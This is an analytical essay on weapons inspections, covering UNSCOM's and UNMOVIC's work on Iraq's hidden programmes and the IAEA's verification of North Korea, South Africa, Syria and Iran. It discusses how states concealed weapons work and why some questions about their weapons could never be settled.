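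The packaging did not fit Iraq's story either. Growth media spoil quickly once a container is open, so hospitals usually buy packs of a kilogram or less. Iraq's media had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, and they did not include the types hospitals use most.

Iraq said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of media to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. It said that none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. No one had sent the looted hospitals replacements, although tonnes of the same media were still in storage. Iraq produced documents to support this account and then admitted that it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM later learned that officials had prepared the story as early as June 1991, when they transferred media to a health ministry company with forged import papers. In 1992 they had health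 departments sign false receipts for media that the weapons programme had already used up.

The tonnages in UNSCOM's reports differ because they measure different things. The 39 tonnes are what the import agency bought in 1988. By 1999 Iraq had acknowledged importing more than 40 tonnes in 1988, and UNSCOM knew of at least another 600 kilograms that Iraq had not declared. The detailed tables in the 1999 report add up to about 32 tonnes because they cover just the four main types. UNSCOM gave 22 tonnes both as the stock that inspectors had found by April 1995 and as the amount destroyed under their supervision in 1996, but it thought that some of the media destroyed had come from outside the programme. The missing amount fell from 17 tonnes in 1995 to a minimum of about 2.2 tonnes in 1999, mainly because Iraq had by then declared that it used some 13 tonnes to make biological agents.

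Iraq's later declarations show that a balance can also come out too neatly. Iraq claimed to have lost 705 kilograms of one type of medium, mostly to thieves who broke into a school where staff had stored it during the war. UNSCOM had reason to believe that the school had never held any. It suspected Iraq had calculated the loss to make the total come to zero.

### What inspectors knew before Kamel defected

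On 10 April 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the media and other supplies at least partly to make biological weapons. Iraq refused to discuss the subject, then offered in May to settle it once inspectors had closed their other files. When Ekeus visited Baghdad at the end of May, Aziz said Iraq could settle the biological issue in late June if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. Ekeus replied that UNSCOM's remaining questions about missiles and chemical weapons were no longer significant for judging whether Iraq had given up those capabilities. He still insisted on answers to them, and would not drop the biological questions.

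On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made two biological agents in bulk, anthrax spores and botulinum toxin. It denied putting them into weapons, and repeated the denial in a written declaration on 4 August. On 17 August, after Kamel had left, Iraq withdrew that declaration and admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

UNSCOM's reports of April 1995 (United Nations) and January 1999 (United Nations) show how much changed in each area:

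| Programme | Position by the end of July 1995 | What Iraq disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Iraq had admitted to making two agents in bulk | It had filled bombs and missile warheads, made further agents and used two civilian sites |
| Chemical | Iraq had admitted to making 260 kilograms of VX, a nerve agent | It had made 3.9 tonnes |
| Missiles | UNSCOM had nearly finished its accounting | Iraq had secretly built and flown a new missile, the J-1, after inspections began |

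Kamel therefore doesn't deserve the credit for exposing Iraq's production of biological agents, because inspectors had forced Iraq to admit it weeks earlier. He doesn't deserve all the credit for VX either, because UNSCOM already had evidence that Iraq had done more than it declared. He has a stronger claim to credit for the J-1, a missile that Iraq worked on from about August 1991 until May 1993 and flew six times in early 1993. Iraq hid the project inside its declared work on a permitted missile and removed J-1 parts before inspectors visited. Iraq says the J-1 never flew further than 134 kilometres, within the 150-kilometre limit, but UNSCOM judged that it could exceed the limit. UNSCOM had to revise its conclusions most on missiles and chemical weapons, the areas where it had been most satisfied.

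Iraq, not Kamel, supplied the famous documents. Shortly after he left, officials led inspectors to a chicken farm outside Baghdad that supposedly belonged to him, where they found about 150 crates of papers and other material. Tucker thinks Iraq was trying to reduce the value of whatever Kamel might tell. Of more than a million pages, only about 200 documents concerned biological weapons, and many of those were reprints of foreign scientific articles. Aerial images showed that several shipping containers had left the farm shortly before the inspectors arrived, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had sorted the papers first. Iraq's fear of what Kamel knew probably helped inspectors more on biological weapons than the documents did.

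### The dispute over VX

Iraq's account of VX grew in stages. In 1991 it declared only laboratory research. By March 1995 it had admitted to 260 kilograms and to filling three aerial bombs as an experiment. In 1996 it raised the amount to 3.9 tonnes but still denied having turned VX into a usable weapon.

In 1998 UNSCOM tested fragments of the special missile warheads that Iraq had secretly destroyed in 1991. One national laboratory found chemicals that VX leaves behind when it breaks down. Iraq disputed the result. It had declared that these warheads had never held any chemical agent and their containers had touched only alcohols.

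Later that year three national laboratories tested fragments from other warheads. According to *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, all three found a compound associated with decontamination. One also found a possible trace of a nerve agent, though not necessarily VX. UNSCOM's report of January 1999 makes the evidence of VX sound stronger. It refers to "laboratories" detecting VX residues, and quotes a meeting of experts who concluded that the residues contradicted Iraq's declarations.

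The tests are stronger evidence against Iraq's story about alcohol than for VX. Three laboratories found signs of decontamination, which a container that had held only alcohol would not need. Only one laboratory found evidence of VX. The second round of tests did not confirm that result, but it did not refute it either, because it used different fragments.

UNSCOM could have strengthened its position. It first examined the warhead fragments in 1992 but did not test them thoroughly until six years later. UNMOVIC later required at least two outside laboratories to analyse every sample independently. It would also give Iraq a portion of each sample, keep another for reference, and own all the raw data. Iraq could then have challenged a result by testing its own portion.

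### Borrowed experts

UNSCOM drew most of its inspectors from national governments, which lent them for two weeks or more at a time. Tucker names ten main contributors, including the United States, Russia, France and Britain. Teams ranged from three members to more than 50. The technical experts often came from national defence laboratories, and they worked with interpreters, translators, a photographer and an operations officer. UNSCOM wanted the right mix of skills, but for political reasons it also needed people from many countries.

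Weapons specialists were valuable because the evidence at a factory with both civilian and military uses is often in small details. At Al Hakam, for example, Iraq claimed to be making a pesticide as well as animal feed, but experts could see that one machine was unsuitable for that pesticide. Tucker particularly valued inspectors who came back for several missions, since they knew the history and could notice when an answer changed. Most teams disbanded after writing their reports, so UNSCOM also needed a permanent staff in New York to remember what the teams had learned.

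UNMOVIC also concluded that an inspection team at Al Hakam needed experts in making vaccines and single-cell protein as well as experts in biological weapons. The weapons experts gave Al Hakam too much benefit of the doubt because it fell short of what they expected a weapons plant to look like. People who had run a real feed factory could have tested the cover story by asking whether the equipment, staff and budget made sense for the product.

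### Borrowed intelligence

UNSCOM relied on governments for satellite pictures, reports from defectors and advice on what a hidden weapons site might look like to decide where to look. Because the sharpness of the pictures was secret, governments let only the chairman's office and chief inspectors see them, and UNSCOM's analysts could not keep copies to study. UNSCOM could therefore act on a picture without being able to check what the government that supplied it said it showed.

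To reduce this dependence, UNSCOM borrowed an American U-2 spy plane, which began flying over Iraq in September 1991. UNSCOM chose the targets and its analysts kept the developed film. By 1996 its own assessment unit was identifying most of the sites for surprise inspections. But UNSCOM had to tell the United States before each flight which places it wanted to photograph, which revealed what the inspectors suspected. The United States could also have taken the plane back. The U-2 is therefore an odd example of how an inspectorate can gather its own intelligence and stay independent of the governments that support it, although Tucker considers it one.

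The inspectors also had divided loyalties. They had the legal status of international civil servants and were told not to take orders from any government. But they were on loan from governments and would return to them, and Tucker admits that national interests influenced many of them, if only unconsciously. This gave Iraq grounds to question their impartiality even when their findings were right, especially when a result came from a single national laboratory.

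UNSCOM also depended on governments for the trade records that had exposed the biological programme, because it had no power to open companies' files in other countries. Many governments shared them, but some never answered. In 1999 UNSCOM still could not verify Iraq's purchases of several thousand tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons, because the foreign suppliers had not provided the information it had asked for.

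## Why did inspectors still doubt Iraq after it had disarmed?

When UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, they were still asking about weapons that Iraq had destroyed in 1991. They had accepted false declarations from Iraq for four years, and they could not accept a later one even though it was largely true.

### The open items

UNSCOM had accounted for most of what it knew about. Its *Disarmament* (1999) reports that it had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. Inspectors had identified engine remains from 83 of the 85 missiles Iraq said it had destroyed in secret.

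Other gaps in Iraq's account were harder to resolve. Iraq said that it had "lost" 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas soon after the Gulf War, and that their contents would have decayed long ago. Inspectors then recovered a dozen mustard shells from an old storage site and found the agent still 94 to 97 percent pure. This meant that the 550 shells would probably still work if Iraq was hiding them, though it didn't show that Iraq was.

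In July 1998 inspectors also found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If so, it could have had that many more left in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and refused to give it back. *Disarming Iraq* (Conetta, 2003) puts the difference at 6,526 bombs and reports Iraq's explanation that the document left out the records of three airbases. Nobody had seen the extra bombs, which were inferred from the difference between two sets of Iraqi figures.

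Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 under UNMOVIC, led by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. His staff reviewed the files and sorted about 100 open questions into 29 clusters. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), only a few of the questions were open because evidence contradicted Iraq's account, and the rest were open because there was no convincing evidence either way.

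The new inspections found little. Blix (2003), in *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*, said that teams looking for mobile biological weapons plants had found food-testing laboratories, workshops and seed-processing equipment. Searches with ground-penetrating radar had found no underground factories. Inspectors did find that Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq had destroyed 34 of them by the day Blix spoke. UNMOVIC (2004) describes 18 rocket warheads designed for chemical agents, of which Iraq declared four and inspectors discovered 14. None showed any sign of a prohibited chemical.

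### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the American-led invasion of March 2003, a team of weapons experts called the Iraq Survey Group searched for the missing weapons. It could go anywhere it wanted in occupied Iraq, according to the Acronym Institute, and it published its conclusions on 30 September 2004. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) judged that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Its other main findings bear directly on UNSCOM's list:

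| Area | What UNSCOM could not settle in 1999 | What the Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 550 mustard shells, about 6,000 aerial bombs, and how much VX Iraq had made and whether it had put any into weapons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; only a small number of old, abandoned munitions turned up |
| Biological | The whole programme, including how many bombs Iraq had filled | Iraq appears to have destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992 |
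| Missiles | Seven Iraqi-built missiles, about 50 conventional warheads and over 500 tonnes of propellant | No evidence that Iraq kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991 |

UNSCOM was still right to be suspicious for most of its existence, although by the end Iraq was mainly hiding its past. Iraq greatly expanded its biological plant at Al Hakam between 1992 and 1994, while inspectors were visiting, and the group judged that it gave up the biological programme only in late 1995. Its intelligence service ran laboratories that Iraq never declared. After inspectors left in 1998, engineers drew up plans for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres.

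The Survey Group could not resolve every question either. It lacked the evidence to show that Iraq had destroyed all its biological weapons, and thought that fragments of up to 25 bombs might still be undiscovered. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that he could not definitively rule out retained stocks, although he believed there were none, RFE/RL reported. Even though the Americans by then occupied the country and held many of its former leaders prisoner, they could not prove that everything was gone, so Iraq could hardly have proved it to visiting inspectors.

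### Why Iraq could not prove the truth

Iraq claimed that it had used or destroyed every banned weapon it ever had, so its material balance came to zero. Inspectors could not confirm this because Iraq had destroyed weapons secretly in 1991. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had wanted to get rid of items that would otherwise "complicate matters and prolong the process", but the secret destruction gave inspectors years of extra work.

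Excavation could answer only some of the inspectors' questions. In early 2003 Iraq re-excavated a disposal site that inspectors had earlier considered too dangerous to investigate fully, and found eight complete bombs. It also proposed measuring how much anthrax it had poured into the ground elsewhere. Blix welcomed the effort but pointed out that even a good measurement would be open to interpretation, and that inspectors would still need to know how much anthrax Iraq had made. In another case, Iraq said it had melted down some 15,900 empty munitions but, as Conetta notes, could show only the ingots. Inspectors could weigh the ingots but couldn't tell from them what the metal had been used for.

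In August 1998, Iraq tried to shift the burden of proof by demanding that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information and shifting the burden would invite serious error. The refusal was sensible, since Iraq had repeatedly said that documents did not exist and then produced them. But Iraq still had to prove that it had disarmed, which it might have been unable to do even if it had wanted to.

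Conetta calls it a fragile assumption that Iraq could have supplied a full and consistent record. He points out that American government auditors found the Pentagon had lost track of 1.2 million protective suits in peacetime. *Regime Strategic Intent* (CIA, 2004), the Survey Group's chapter on Saddam's decisions, supports him on one point, reporting that Saddam gave his most sensitive orders by word of mouth. Some of the policy papers that inspectors wanted may therefore never have existed.

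### The cheater's dilemma

Missing records explain why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed, but not why it kept withholding information it could have revealed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraq's leaders had no good option, because both further revelations and continued denial made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions.

The dilemma arises because a true admission by a state known to have cheated fills a gap in the record but also proves that its previous declaration was false. An inspector who learns of one hidden programme has good reason to think another is more likely. A state that has never cheated can correct a mistake without raising this suspicion.

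In an Oxford lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) used captured Iraqi records and the private archives of officials and scientists to show how Iraq's leaders disagreed over what to admit. In early 1995, when UNSCOM had strong evidence of the biological programme, Tariq Aziz wanted to admit to it and end the matter. Hussein Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons inside its chemical declarations, so a confession would lead inspectors to reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July 1995 to making biological agents but not weapons, which hardly anyone could believe. Officials also had crimes to hide, including tests on political prisoners, and worried about facing their own Nuremberg trials.

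Kamel turned out to be right. After he defected, Iraq handed over its hidden papers, and sceptics on the Security Council took them as proof that it was always hiding something. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) confirms that inspectors had to reassess the Iraqi programmes after each new revelation. Small admissions could also raise suspicion. Harrer, quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), gives the example of a filament-winding machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten. Mentioning it would only have made them ask what else Iraq had left out.

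Saddam also had trouble making his officials cooperate. In early 2003 the head of Iraq's monitoring directorate spent hours pleading with staff to give inspectors what they wanted, and some still refused. A few people had hidden centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. The Iraq Survey Group found two cases in which enrichment scientists had kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative. A government can therefore submit a false declaration without knowing it.

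Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, puts more of the blame on Washington. In his chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, he argues that the main obstacle to full disclosure was the difficulty of convincing Baghdad that sanctions could ever end. Braut-Hegghammer reports that Iraq stopped trying after 1997, when the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that sanctions would stay whatever Iraq did. The speech Conetta quotes was milder. In it, Albright said that Iraq had to comply with every Security Council resolution, but implied that Saddam never would. Iraqi officials had little reason to care about the difference. Pauly's explanation fits the cheater's dilemma, because confessing was already risky and made even less sense if it would not end sanctions.

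### What an empty search proves

Inspectors who search and find nothing should become less suspicious, but by how much depends on how good the search was. Let p be the belief, before the search, that weapons remain, and d the chance that the search would find them if they did. Inspectors can come back empty-handed in two ways. Either the weapons exist and the search missed them, which has probability p(1 − d), or there are none, which has probability 1 − p. The belief that weapons remain is then:

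p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

Suppose that p is 0.8 and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 30 percent chance of finding weapons that were there, the belief falls to 0.74, so the inspectors have learned very little. If it had a 90 percent chance, the belief falls to 0.29. To get down to 0.05, they would need a search with nearly a 99 percent chance. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured p or d for Iraq. But they show that weak searches make it hard to clear an innocent state as well as to catch a guilty one.

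Iraq's past deception gave everyone a reason to start with a high p. It also lowered d, because inspectors knew that Iraq had fooled them before and could not treat an empty building as strong evidence of disarmament.

The value of d also depends on what the inspectors are looking for. A search might have a 90 percent chance of finding a large arsenal but only a 30 percent chance of finding a few dozen shells. Finding nothing would then make the arsenal much less likely but the shells only slightly less likely. Conetta argues that more than 2,000 inspections since 1991 without finding a large hidden store should have raised confidence that there wasn't one. He is right about large stores, but the argument is weaker for small ones, because 2,000 inspections are not 2,000 independent chances to find them if the same methods keep missing the same hiding places.

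### What inspectors reported and what governments concluded

Inspectors called the missing weapons "unaccounted for", meaning they could not say what had happened to them. Blix told the Security Council that he needed credible accounts, or the banned items themselves, "if they exist". UNSCOM had been less careful in 1999, when it wrote that the 550 mustard shells would be ready for combat use. A hurried reader could easily take that to mean Iraq had them.

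Braut-Hegghammer says that the governments of all the countries of Europe and the Middle East, including those that opposed the war, believed Iraq might still have weapons or programmes. She traces the American view to 1991, when the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to preserve future options, not because it feared exposure of its past. That judgement was reasonable at the time, but she finds that nobody seriously revisited it as Iraq's behaviour changed.

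In early 2003 the inspectors' account of Iraq differed from the American one. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress, the inspectors said Iraq was cooperating well on access but had not supplied substantive evidence of disarmament. In February the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, used intelligence to tell the Security Council that Iraq was evading disarmament. Council members largely agreed that Iraq had not cooperated fully, but disagreed about whether to continue inspections or go to war.

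The United States and Britain alleged that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but Iraq said they were for rockets. The IAEA brought in centrifuge specialists and examined Iraq's designs, purchase records and committee minutes. It concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion. Braut-Hegghammer faults the agency for taking weeks to pass on Iraq's answers.

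The Washington view was discredited during the occupation. The Washington Times (2004) reported that David Kay, who had led inspections in 1991 and was the Survey Group's first head, said prewar assessments had been "almost all wrong". Senior American officials had cited Iraqi stockpiles as a central reason for invading. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) shows that scholars still disagree about whether fear of such weapons was the main cause of the war.

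### How well inspection had worked

Before the invasion, Cortright, Lopez and Millar (2002) argued in *Winning Without War* that inspections, sanctions and military deterrence had together reduced the threat from Iraq's weapons. By Conetta's count, inspectors had destroyed more than 38,500 chemical munitions, filled and empty, and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

Monitoring also seems to have discouraged Iraq from resuming banned weapons work. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq halted its secret missile projects of 1992 and 1993 once monitoring was fully in place, and resumed banned missile work only when inspectors were absent between 1999 and 2002. UNMOVIC was judging the UN's own inspections, but the Survey Group, which had no such stake, also found that they had dramatically slowed missile development, which sped up after 1998.

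Inspections alone did not disarm Iraq. The Survey Group thought Saddam held back because he wanted sanctions lifted, and that he meant to rebuild his weapons afterwards. It found no written plan and relied heavily on what prisoners said about his wishes, so his intentions are less certain than the absence of stockpiles. Sanctions greatly harmed ordinary Iraqis and were already weakening by 2000, and Iraq let inspectors return in 2002 only under heavy outside pressure.

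Where Iraq could not account for old weapons and nobody could settle what had happened to them, UNMOVIC's answer was stronger monitoring. This could make up for some of the missing proof, because inspectors could watch for new production without knowing exactly what had happened in 1991. Blix told the Council that resolving the main remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", and that monitoring would have to continue after that.

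## How did nuclear inspectors catch up after 1991, and where do they still trail?

In 1992, while UNSCOM was still taking much of Iraq's account on trust, the IAEA caught another government making a false declaration within months. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under it until 1992. It declared that it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, and the plutonium in them did not match that declaration.

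### How plutonium shows its age

Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element that differ in weight. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into a different element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing, the chemical treatment that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, also removes the americium. It then builds up again at a known rate, so a laboratory can work out when someone last purified the plutonium. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about:

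e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3 ≈ 0.0485 per year

The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. Samples taken in 1992 indicated at least three reprocessing campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only in 1990, they should all have shown roughly 10 percent. Poor chemical separation can leave americium behind and make plutonium look older than it is, but it could not make plutonium from 1990 look as if it came from 1991.

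The mix of plutonium isotopes also contradicted the declaration. A reactor first makes plutonium-239, and the longer the fuel stays in, the more of that plutonium turns into heavier isotopes. Reprocessing does not change the mix, so the traces of plutonium left in the waste should have the same mix as the plutonium extracted. At Yongbyon the two differed, so some of the waste must have come from fuel whose plutonium North Korea had not shown inspectors, and the plutonium it had shown them must have left waste somewhere else.

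Neither test could show how much plutonium was missing, because a ratio is the same for a gram as for ten kilograms. Inspectors needed to examine the waste to estimate the amount, and American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea seemed to have hidden it. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The next year it unloaded the reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods that could have revealed the reactor's history. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

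North Korean officials let inspectors take the samples, so they seem not to have expected the results to expose them. Until 1991 the IAEA had mostly counted, weighed and measured what a state presented, and a government could prepare for that by making sure the declared amount of material was there. The agency had begun analysing traces only the year before, in Iraq, and American laboratories helped it with the samples from Yongbyon. To pass this test, North Korea would have needed a false history that matched the chemistry of every surface and waste tank the inspectors sampled.

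### South Africa opens its records

Inspectors learned much more in South Africa, where the government wanted them to succeed. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining. Like Iraq, it had done this without international witnesses, and it had also destroyed many of the design papers.

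But South Africa still had the highly enriched uranium from the bombs and the operating records of the plant that had produced it. Inspectors could therefore check a balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

If South Africa had withheld enough enriched uranium for another bomb, the declared product would have been too small to match the feed and the waste. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the government also granted access at any time and anywhere, which let the IAEA reconstruct the programme's history and check that South Africa had declared all of it. The balance could not be exact, because an enrichment plant leaves a lot of waste and small measurement errors add up. The IAEA concluded only that it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

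South Africa had destroyed its weapons but kept the nuclear material, so its secrecy left inspectors with more evidence than Iraq's did. It also had less to lose by telling the truth, because it had built the bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What each reform can reveal

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of its methods meant to produce proposals in time for a 1995 conference on the treaty. The agency already had the legal authority to carry out some of the proposals, such as taking environmental samples in places that inspectors already visited, and its board let it go ahead with these in 1995. The others needed the consent of each state. They became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997.

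Environmental sampling, unlike material accounting, can reveal material that nobody declared. A speck of uranium far too small to weigh still has a measurable enrichment level. If a plant declares that it enriches uranium to 5 percent, a particle enriched to 20 percent contradicts the declaration, even if every declared kilogram is in place. But sampling does not show how much material there was, and inspectors must first reach the right building.

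The Additional Protocol covers activities that may involve no nuclear material. A factory that makes centrifuge parts, for example, holds no uranium, so material accounting would miss it. The protocol requires states to report such manufacturing, along with uranium mining, some research and the buildings on their nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit to check the report or resolve a question.

The IAEA also asked states to tell it about new plants much sooner. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, explains the change. The original rule normally required a state to supply design information at least 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. The new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the state decides to build. Inspectors can then learn the layout before builders close up walls or bury pipes.

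Satellite images let the agency watch places that inspectors cannot enter. In February 2026, its analysts saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and the agency asked to inspect the complex. Accounting reports would not have shown this traffic. But the images could not show what the vehicles carried or whether the uranium was still in the tunnels.

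Trade records and published sources can give even earlier warning. A scientific paper or a purchase of special steel may show that a state is interested in enrichment years before it has any uranium to enrich. UNSCOM had similarly exposed Iraq's biological programme by tracing its imports of growth media. But many goods have innocent uses, so a suspicious purchase usually gives inspectors reason to ask questions but seldom proves what the goods are for.

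### How long the new powers took

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Inspectors discover Iraq's secret nuclear programme |
| 1992 | The IAEA's board reaffirms the right to special inspections and asks for earlier design information |
| 1993 | Programme 93+2 begins; North Korea refuses a special inspection |
| 1995 | The board lets the agency use the measures that need no new legal authority |
| May 1997 | The board approves the Model Additional Protocol |
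| December 1997 | Australia becomes the first state to bring a protocol into force |
| June 2025 | 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements have a protocol in force |

The technical methods spread faster than the legal rights. Inspectors were using environmental sampling in Iraq in 1991, and it was routine by about 1996. The Additional Protocol took six years to write, and 28 years after that about a quarter of the states still did not have one in force. On average, about five states a year brought it into force, so the remaining 47 would need another nine years at that rate. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the states most willing to accept the protocol have already done so.

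A state can also stop applying the protocol. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 but never brought it fully into force, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The totals therefore overstate how far inspectors' powers have grown, because a government with something to hide can decline the protocol or abandon it.

### The reactor in the Syrian desert

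In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed an almost finished nuclear reactor near the Euphrates, in Syria's eastern province of Deir al-Zor. The IAEA had not known about it. Syria had no Additional Protocol in force, and the builders had hidden the reactor's distinctive shape behind false walls. The agency received American intelligence about the site only in April 2008, seven months after the raid.

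Commercial satellites could have photographed the building at any time, but analysts had no reason to study it. As an invented example, suppose a country has 5,000 large buildings in remote places, one of which is a secret reactor, and analysts have a 90 percent chance of flagging the reactor but also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other buildings. That would produce about 50 false alarms, and any one flagged building would have less than a 2 percent chance of being the reactor. Even good image analysts therefore need a tip about where to look.

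Syria allowed one visit, in June 2008, after it had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. Samples still contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli bombs, but bombs that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Syria then refused access to other places that seemed connected to the reactor. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel*. Bashar al-Assad's government still called it a conventional military base.

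The investigation then stalled for over a decade. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025), inspectors took samples in 2024 at three places linked to the reactor and found uranium that had come from human activity. Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, gave the IAEA unrestricted access in 2025.

On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the agency to disclose a store of nuclear material and invite inspectors to see it, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Israel and the United States had been watching one suspected store, "Site 99", for two years. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, with the rest scrap and waste, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The rods amount to about one full load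 for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon, which the Syrian reactor resembled, according to EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The agency confirmed that Syria had made the fuel in its own secret plant.

Syria had never declared any of the 73 tonnes. The laboratories and analysts had reached roughly the right conclusion by 2011, but proving it took another 15 years and a change of government. Even full access has not revealed everything. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the reactor would have been very efficient at producing material for weapons, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The IAEA's board removed Syria's non-compliance from its agenda in September 2026, according to *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (Fares, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

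### Iran's undeclared sites

The IAEA also needed outside help to find Iran's enrichment programme. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group publicly named a secret site at Natanz, where Iran was building a large centrifuge plant. Iran told inspectors that it had developed its centrifuges itself and had never tested them with uranium.

Environmental sampling disproved this. Iran made inspectors wait months to take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where it had made centrifuge parts, and renovated the rooms in the meantime. The samples, taken in August 2003, still contained particles of enriched uranium, and by October Iran had admitted testing centrifuges with uranium there. Some particles were highly enriched, which at first suggested that Iran had gone much further than it admitted. The agency later found that most of these had probably arrived on second-hand parts from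 Pakistan. Sampling showed that Iran's declaration was false, but inspectors needed Pakistan's help to work out the true history.

A second investigation arose partly from nuclear files that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. This time Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, so the agency could ask to enter places where Iran had declared nothing. Iran at first refused access to two of them. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, inspectors took samples at a location of their choosing after an agreement in August 2020. They eventually found traces of uranium at several undeclared sites.

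By 2025 the agency had enough evidence to assess four such locations. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes the agency's report of 31 May as clear evidence that Iran had violated its obligations, but notes that the agency found no evidence of a current secret weapons programme. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution accused Iran of "sanitizing locations", according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran. The clean-up left some uranium behind but probably removed much of the evidence of what the sites were for.

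This was the best test of the protocol, because it let inspectors enter places they had chosen. It worked in that they found uranium. But they knew where to go partly because of stolen documents, and Iran could delay them and refuse to explain the results.

### What the IAEA knows about Iran in late 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with it. Some inspections then resumed, and in November 2025 Grossi told the board that inspectors had visited many of the facilities the attacks had not affected (IAEA, 2025). They had still not returned to the bombed facilities when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and verification stopped.

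Iran has 22 declared nuclear facilities and one other location where it uses nuclear material. Between the February attacks and early June, the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power plant. From June to September it had no access to any of these sites, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States. In the following quarter inspectors went only to Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). On 19 November the four governments again pressed Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites and accused it of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026).

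The IAEA says it can no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stock. Its figures are for 13 June 2025, when it estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of those 440.9 kilograms. If all 440.9 kilograms were enriched to 60 percent, they would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. By the agency's rough measure of 25 kilograms per bomb, that could supply about ten bombs if Iran enriched the uranium further.

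Inspectors have lost what they call "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that lets them trust an earlier measurement. Checking the old seals cannot restore that record once it breaks, so inspectors have to find the uranium and measure it again. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month, but it has not checked this stock for nearly 18 months.

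Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to determine where all the uranium went. If they found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the rest might be under rubble, or Iran might have moved it. Iran's government, like Iraq's before it, might be unable to give a full account even if it tried, in Iran's case because foreign bombing may have destroyed some of the evidence.

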